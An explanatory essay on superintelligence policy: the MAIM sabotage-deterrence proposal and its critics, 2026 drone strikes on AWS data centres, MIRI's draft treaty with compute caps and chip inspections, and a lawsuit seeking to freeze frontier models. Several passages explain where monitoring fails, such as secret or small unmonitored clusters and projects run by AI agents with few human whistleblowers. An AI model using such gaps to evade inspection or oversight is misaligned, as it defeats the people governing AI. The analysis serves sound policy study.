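In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that great powers will sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared to launch nuclear missiles because the other could still fire back.

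The argument is that a state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. They therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong, and a promise to use the AI peacefully would not reassure them.

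*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, argues that stopping such a project is also easier than protecting it. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down. Since every government knows this about itself and its rivals, a leader who expects sabotage will not bid for dominance and will prefer to negotiate.

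MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. The punishment is also milder, because the offending state loses a project rather than its cities. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

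The idea of bombing data centres predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, wrote that countries with a treaty against frontier AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, so any state with good enough spies and weapons could act on its own judgement.

### From spying to missiles

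Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures. States would begin with spying, which they already do. If they found something alarming, the next step would be covert sabotage, so that a training run failed or produced a disappointing model. Overt cyberattacks would follow and then, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The step after that is wider conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a regime may arise by default, and includes the chip supply chain among the targets of the violent measures.

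Each measure is also supposed to warn the rival that worse may follow. Covert sabotage delays the rival's project, but it doesn't serve as a warning if the rival blames its own engineers for the failed run.

The proposal includes several further measures meant to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack, and keep talking as the technology changed. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They would let rivals see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, at first by tolerating spying and later perhaps by agreeing to inspections. They would also limit the defences around their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

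Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it was unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter defending the MAIM paper replied that it was both. In the commenter's view, large AI projects are vulnerable now, and states should try to keep them that way even if better methods or better security would make them safer from attack.

### Can a rival tell when to strike?

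AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because, if the United States approaches superintelligence in small steps, China has no obvious place to draw a line. They list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, such as clear red lines and certain retaliation, and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

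Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these conditions don't apply, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They also propose a red line at intelligence recursion, meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people directing it. They add that a red line can work even if it is vague. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has tested the threshold.

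That answers the complaint about vagueness better than it answers the complaint about evidence. A vague red line against attacking the power grid works partly because everyone can see a blackout. There is no such visible sign when a company lets its AI agents choose their own experiments, because the building, the chips and the electricity bill can all stay the same.

Jason Ross Arnold develops this point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, new designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost much less to develop than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold adds that a foreign intelligence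 service would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. A government in a race also has a strong incentive to make its progress look slower than it is.

Mistakes could go either way. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States taking this for a bid for superintelligence. Such errors would be common even with good spies, because real bids are rare. Suppose that one suspicious project in fifty is a real bid, and that the spies raise the alarm over 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

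$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.1}\approx0.16.$$

More than four alarms in five would be false. A frightened government might act on them anyway. Let *D* be the harm it expects if a rival's bid succeeds, *W* the harm it expects from attacking, including the risk of war, and *q* the chance that the attack works. If *p* is the probability that the bid is real, attacking looks better than waiting when

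$$p>\frac{W}{qD}.$$

If domination seems ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking, and the attack is sure to work, the government will attack whenever the probability of domination is above 10 per cent, which includes the 16 per cent alarm. If the attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and the government waits. Governments that can sabotage reliably would therefore act on weaker evidence, which is worrying because MAIM depends on sabotage being reliable.

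Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They think their proposals would reduce it by getting governments to talk and to open their data centres to checks. They are partly right, because a government with no doctrine could also panic. But a doctrine of sabotage immediately gives officials plans, weapons and a justification for acting on their fears, whereas some of the inspection technology does not yet exist. Spying has a similar drawback because, as Arnold notes, a service close enough to judge a rival's progress is also close enough to steal its methods.

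A rival might steal the leader's weights instead of sabotaging its project. This would narrow the gap without destroying anything, and the defender in the comments counts it as arguably a form of maiming. Theft would help a state that fears domination but not one that fears losing control of AI, since two countries would then have the dangerous system.

### Drones in the Gulf

Wildeford and Delaney thought governments would have to change their outlook before anyone attacked data centres, because training AI was seen as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. In March 2026 Iran attacked several data centres, but it did so during an existing war and apparently without aiming to stop an AI project.

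Drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments. The strikes were the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre, according to a Reuters report cited in The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month.

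The attacks damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, writes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

On 15 September, more than six months later, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. A zone is a separate group of data centres within a region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that AWS designs some services to survive the loss of a zone, but the damage in Bahrain affected several zones. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that AWS was still working on the other two UAE sites.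 AWS planned to replace the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

Most of the customers in the UAE were nevertheless running again elsewhere, after restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach. So a few drones put expensive buildings out of use for at least half a year without stopping most of their customers' work. The customers who suffered permanent losses had kept everything in one place, which a frontier developer is very unlikely to do with its weights.

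An AI developer would probably find it harder than a bank did to move its work to another data centre. Banks and shops need ordinary computing, which AWS could supply from other regions. A frontier training run needs thousands of scarce chips working closely together, and other data centres may not have enough free.

### What one strike would remove

Suppose a company is 60 days into a 90-day training run when missiles destroy the data centre and its chips. The company saved the weights the day before and sent a copy to another city, where it also keeps the code. Its researchers work elsewhere and are unhurt. It can therefore continue the run as soon as it finds other chips.

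Let *R* be the number of days the run still needed, *c* the days of work lost since the last saved copy, and *d* the days it takes to find and prepare other chips. If those chips work at *v* times the speed of the old ones, the strike delays the model by

$$d+\frac{R+c}{v}-R.$$

The table assumes that clearing customers' work off other chips takes two weeks, and that replacing the data centre takes 18 months if there are no other chips.

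| When the strike comes | Other chips available | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the run | Half as many | 104 days |
| Day 60 | As many as before | 15 days |
| Day 60 | Half as many | 46 days |
| Day 60 | None | About 18 months |
| After the run has finished | Half as many | 14 days, until the model is in use again |

How long sabotage delays a project depends mostly on whether the company can get other chips. A very large company could lose one site without much financial trouble. Haranas reports that Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and that its latest campus in Louisiana will cost $6 billion, less than 3 per cent of that total. The company would have more trouble finding chips than money, because computing capacity is already scarce. But if a government considered the project vital, it could order other companies to hand over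 their chips.

To gain the 18 months, an attacker would also have to destroy the other chips or cut off the supply of new ones. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that this is possible, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a state has gentler ways to disrupt a project, and that the few sites able to train a frontier model are a much smaller target than a whole industry.

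The proposal's answer works better for a training run than for its own red line. Each copy of an AI agent can run separately, and one copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 needs only 8 to 32 chips, so a company could spread thousands of automated researchers over many ordinary data centres. A strike that disabled a quarter of the company's chips for a year would delay its research by about three months, if research slowed in proportion. Larger experiments would be delayed more, because they need many chips in one place.

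Developers can also spread training across several sites or put it underground. Wildeford and Delaney expect multi-site training methods to improve, and think a determined military project might hide in buried data centres. After the drone attacks, the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such protection would take significant time and effort and make a racing state less competitive. They add that if the state also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have ample proof of its hostile intentions.

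That reply may hold for buildings, but networks are easier to protect without anyone outside noticing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A rival government would then have to choose between doing nothing and committing an act of war. Anthropic's work on its own security in 2026, meant to keep out spies and thieves, would also make an American project harder to sabotage quietly. Almost everyone who worries about stolen weights wants such improvements, so MAIM conflicts with one of the most widely supported safety measures.

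### Who would dare?

A state might try for superintelligence even if it expected sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that giving up the project costs a state about as much as having a rival destroy it. Suppose that success is worth *V*, the project costs *C*, and rivals stop it with probability *q*. If losing the project is the only punishment, the bid is worth making when

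$$(1-q)V>C.$$

If *V* is 20 times *C*, rivals would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to make the bid a bad one. Few people would promise that success rate for a cyberattack, or for a strike on an industry that can move its work to other sites. Rivals could add to the punishment by threatening other things the state values, but that brings the wider war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

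Hendrycks and Khoja respond with a weaker claim. Even if a state races regardless, small acts of sabotage would show it that others object, push it away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. If it carried on, everyone would know its intentions. They hope to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. On this account, MAIM is partly a delaying tactic and has to be judged by how long each attack would delay a project. The table gives little reason to expect that a single strike would cause a delay of years.

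The attacker also has to fear retaliation. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. If so, the United States could threaten massive retaliation, protect its projects and keep racing. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

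Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for total dominance the real aggression and sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect other governments to agree as they learn what superintelligence could do. But their best example of a vague red line, the American threat of nuclear retaliation, counts against their argument. If that threat has protected the power grid from foreign hackers, it could also protect an American AI project, at least once Washington counted the project as critical infrastructure. MAIM would then fail to reassure China.

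### If research outruns the decision

A rival needs time to notice a dangerous project, decide what to do and act. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give months to years, and that governments could choose an earlier red line if the recursion proved too late a point to act.

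How long the process takes depends on how far automation speeds up research. If superintelligence is *Y* months away at the old pace, and automated research is *m* times as fast, it will arrive in

$$\frac{Y}{m}\text{ months}.$$

Suppose that *Y* is 60 months and that rivals need four months to collect evidence, decide and strike. They will be in time if *m* is below 15. Sam Altman has spoken of doing a decade's research in a year (*m* = 10), which would leave rivals six months, or in a month (*m* = 120), which would leave them two weeks.

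AI agents sped up research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but this is not yet a recursion by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, because people still choose what the agents work on. However, research can go gradually from mostly human to fully automated as the agents need human help less often, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when it had. Both companies also keep their strongest models to themselves, and rivals learn about the pace of research partly from figures that American companies publish voluntarily and could withhold.

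Faster research also makes a short lead more valuable. If Chinese models are six months behind and research speeds up tenfold in the United States alone, the gap will soon equal five years of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to resort to sabotage in this situation, but sabotage would also achieve less. If research slowed in proportion to the chips lost, a strike that destroyed half of them would still leave it at five times the old pace.

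Mazarr doubts that any country will leap ahead in this way. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, and thinks the results will take years to become military power. He proposes instead that America and China watch each other closely, stay roughly level and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and protect its data centres, so that neither could gain much by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry, and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

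MAIM would leave data centres exposed so that rivals can stop a dangerous project, while Mazarr's plan would protect them so that nobody starts a war over a harmless one. Events in 2026 have not settled which is wiser. Research has sped up more than Mazarr's picture of gradual progress would suggest, but the leading American companies have remained within months of one another and no country has pulled far ahead. If that continues, false alarms are the greater danger and Mazarr's advice is better. If one project does pull far ahead, or its owner loses control of it, protecting its data centres would make the project very hard for anyone else to stop.

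Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect sabotage to be the permanent solution. They think wary governments would agree to a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to accept inspections.

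## A draft treaty to halt AI research

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that covers what a halt to AI research would forbid and how governments would catch anyone who cheated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable AI until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

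The coalition would have to include almost every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They call these numbers guesses, and they acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty.

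A council would govern the coalition. Its first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would track chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits as AI changed.

### Limits on training

The main limits depend on how much computation a training run uses, and no run could use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. They would see the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

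Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit slightly below the compute used for good models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The same limit now allows more capable models, because they estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in December 2026 could match one of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

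Someone violating the treaty might try to avoid detection by using a few chips for a long time. Owners would therefore have to keep any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might make use of half of that. A run of *F* operations on *n* chips then takes

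$$t=\frac{F}{n\times5\times10^{14}}\text{ seconds}.$$

The table applies this to clusters of different sizes. The middle column is for a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which would apply to further training of existing models.

| H100s | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (permission needed) | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (limit for existing models) | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
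| 16 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take about one week to reach the threshold for needing permission and about two years to reach the ban on new models. Their times are shorter because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. By either estimate, somebody with the largest unmonitored cluster could do a run that needs permission without asking for it, but would need years to reach the ban.

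The bottom row is more worrying. A data centre with 100,000 chips, which its owner could keep under the treaty, would pass the limit in an afternoon. If a government expelled the inspectors, it could finish a run a hundred times the limit in 23 days. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen this to perhaps a decade or more, but people would lose most of the AI they use now. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors and the threat of enforcement, including force as a last resort.

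### Finding the chips and watching them

The draft gives each country 120 days to find and declare its large clusters. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. The largest data centres are easy to find, because one H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home and satellites can see the transmission lines, but small clusters are much harder to find. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day but clusters of about 16 chips only in the second year, which doesn't fit the 120-day deadline. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

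New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

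Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could fit cables that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one. They could also rerun a sample of the owner's declared work and compare the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said in 2024 that most technical methods of this kind needed years of development, but that inspectors with enough access could often do without them. The draft treaty bans research into training one model across several data centres, which the paper warned might become possible with perhaps 5,000 chips in each.

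If a country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But every inspection of this kind would need the council's unanimous approval, so at first the United States and China, the two countries best able to run a secret project, could each block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other. Still, this is a serious gap in a treaty written on the assumption that the two sides don't trust each other.

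### What researchers can do with eight chips

Even perfect control of large clusters would become less useful as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, then the largest cluster that governments can safely ignore shrinks from 16 chips to

$$\frac{16}{3^{t}}$$

after *t* years. This reaches a single chip in about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would follow. The real rate may be lower for small models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains came at large scale. But Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, which would give inspectors little warning.

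A chip limit might prevent this if researchers needed many chips to find better methods. Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the draft treaty, tested that idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and DeepSeek had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models these were based on. For each one, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the capacity of the chips used.

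Someone with no more than 8 H100s could have developed about half of the improvements. A cap on total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would also have ruled out only about half of them. The researchers who invented the transformer used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, on a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. At the speed assumed in the table, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could repeat every experiment in their paper in under an hour and a half.

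Some improvements in methods take very little calculation but many chips. For example, developing ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Under the treaty's limit, no one could have developed it the same way unnoticed. But Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically.

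That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the papers mostly report experiments that worked. The researchers had usually tried other ideas first, which also used compute. A method that works on a small model also has to be tested on a large one, and only some of the papers include that test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites experienced researchers who say that many promising ideas fail it. Somebody with 16 chips could therefore collect many ideas without knowing which were worth using.

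Newer improvements have also used more resources. Barnett found that the compute used in the experiments, excluding those that needed almost none, grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the capacity of the hardware by about 2.1. If these trends continued, a typical improvement in 2028 would involve around 1,000 H100s, far more than anyone could use unmonitored. But researchers may have used more chips simply because they had more. With fewer, they might run smaller experiments and look for different kinds of improvement.

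### Banning the research

Because of this, Scher and colleagues would ban some research as well as large training runs. Nobody could work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over hidden clusters, or more efficient AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing such work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

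Such a ban would directly affect relatively few people. The reports on six leading models name a total of 2,708 contributors, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, the paper estimates that top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff. The number who matter most may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, guessed that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous amount of compute to develop a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

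In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that making it illegal to publish better AI algorithms would deter about 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies, leaving the police and intelligence services to deal with the rest. If 99.9 per cent of those 70,000 obeyed, 70 would not. They might achieve little if they were scattered and had no salaries or large computers, but a government that recruited 70 of the best could achieve a good deal.

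Scher is less optimistic. He guesses that a ban would reduce the effort put into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, then at 10 per cent the compute needed for a given ability would fall to a third every ten years instead of every year. It would then take 25 years, rather than two and a half, for one chip to do what 16 can do now. At 1 per cent it would take 250 years.

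Progress would probably slow by less than this. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of the effort need not mean losing nine-tenths of the discoveries. Some of those who carried on might be unusually talented, and AI agents could replace some of those who stopped. Scher's guess is also not independent of Yudkowsky and Soares's, since Scher works at the institute Yudkowsky founded. But even if the slowdown were only fourfold, governments would have ten years before a single chip became as dangerous as 16 were at the start.

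### Catching people who carry on

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and its own hidden data centres. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would generally obey the law but would have the skills and equipment to break it. Academics and small groups might continue their research out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

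He lists 28 ways to catch or hinder them, from established police methods to technology that nobody has finished developing.

| Target | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants |
| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, checks before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, monitoring of what AI models are working on |
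| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Protecting the weights of models that can do research |

For secret projects, Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would work best. He would like governments to offer informants asylum for their families and perhaps money. The SEC, the American financial regulator, already gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For known organisations he prefers automated checks, in which software scans the code and a person looks at it only if the software flags something suspicious.

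He also values checks on training runs in monitored data centres. A hidden team might discover a better method with eight chips, but it would need far more to train a powerful model. If it tried to use a large monitored data centre, inspectors could see that its code contained a method not on the approved list. This would deal with much of the problem Barnett found, because governments could miss a discovery and still stop people from using it at scale.

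It doesn't work if the team has a large data centre of its own. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of even eight H100s. The danger grows as AI takes over research. While people do most of the work, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and the experts may talk. Once AI can do the work, the project needs little besides chips and a copy of the model. With fewer people involved, there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

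Automating AI research would help inspectors in one respect, because monitoring everything an AI agent does raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. But inspectors can monitor only agents running on chips they know about, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data. That would have been easier in 2025, since by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's agents were already doing some of its research.

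The draft treaty is based on what AI models could do in August 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so governments could concentrate on training and let people run existing models fairly freely. If the treaty started now, inspectors would probably also have to check what people were using existing models for. The researchers had hoped to avoid such checks because they are more intrusive and harder to do reliably.

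### Existing models and starting again

The treaty would let companies continue to run their existing models in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that no government could stop people from using open-weight models they had already downloaded. But the chip rule would make the largest models hard to run unnoticed. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an unmonitored cluster could have no more than 1.28 terabytes of chip memory, though that would be enough for smaller models.

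The limit on further training is weaker. With 16 chips, somebody could train an existing model further with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 145 days, without declaring anything. Many harmful changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, can take much less computation. So the draft would prevent large improvements to old models more reliably than it would prevent misuse of the models as they are.

The treaty would have no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods worked on superintelligence. Governments would need ways to prevent misuse and theft. Development would then resume in a cautious project under global monitoring.

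Some researchers hope for a much shorter pause, in which AI would do the alignment research. The paper replies that early AI systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous if they were not aligned. It grants that the plan might work if developers became much more careful, but argues against relying on it.

In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a halt can't last for ever. They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or that somebody would get around the ban. They want to use the intervening decades to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, so that future researchers could get superintelligence right the first time. Their plan relies on a second uncertain technology, which would raise its own ethical objections.

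They also mention a difficulty with any plan to resume research. People who study existing models closely might learn how to build more efficient ones long before they learn how to make them safe, so the work needed to end the halt safely could also help somebody break it.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The authors admit that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued building weapons despite sanctions. If leaders believed that a secret project was close to success, they might also decide it was safer to end the halt and build superintelligence themselves.

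### The price of a halt

Enforcing the ban would take a lot of surveillance. Governments would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher's list also includes lie detectors, which he admits are unreliable, and monitoring software on researchers' computers. He warns that a bad government could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Scher and colleagues answer that a race would be worse for freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They think shared control, narrow powers and openness would reduce the danger from the treaty itself. This is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away, because the surveillance would start decades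 before the protection was needed. It also doesn't help a researcher whose government already abuses its powers, since international inspectors might not be able to prevent the abuse.

The authors concede that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and that it would hurt companies and financial markets. Exceptions for medicine and other applications would preserve some of the benefits, but hospitals would still have to wait for better general-purpose assistants. The authors think the halt is worth these losses because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. As evidence, they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents, all from top AI conferences, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but not how far a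 halt would reduce the risk.

The most immediate obstacle to a treaty is that governments are unwilling. The authors hope that leaders will want one once they understand the danger, and suggest reaching it in stages. The United States and China could begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, then tell each other where their large data centres are and give warning of major training runs. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members would sell AI chips only to each other.

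The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not survive even one country building superintelligence. Their treaty would therefore have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which they modelled much of it. A treaty that only slowed AI research would still be useful if the danger turned out to be smaller than they fear, or if alignment researchers used the extra time well.

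### Asking a judge instead

A halt under national law could start without China's consent. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a San Francisco court, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

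They rely on a California law against unfair competition. According to Swenson, they claim the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. They also say they have had to divert money and effort from other work to deal with the harm. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) adds that they accuse the companies of knowingly creating catastrophic risks. Much of their evidence comes from the executives' own warnings. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

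Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. A judge who agreed would have to define both. Scher and colleagues proposed numerical limits and a technical body partly to settle such questions, but a court has no comparable staff of inspectors.

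An order against the five companies would go much further than Anthropic's postponement of a single training run, but it would not bind Chinese developers or American companies outside the suit. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would delay AI development worldwide by about six months. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on answers from American models. The five companies would also keep their weights, code and chips, so they could resume quickly if a higher court overturned the order.

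Even an unsuccessful suit could have some effect if the plaintiffs got far enough to demand internal documents, because the public knows little about the strongest unreleased models. Politicians might act first. Swenson writes that President Trump has mostly let the companies regulate themselves but is open to more safeguards, and that the Democrats, who won back Congress in November, want to regulate AI. On 13 November, the day after the nonprofits filed the suit, Bot Mutiny reported that no court had ruled on it and no company had filed a response.
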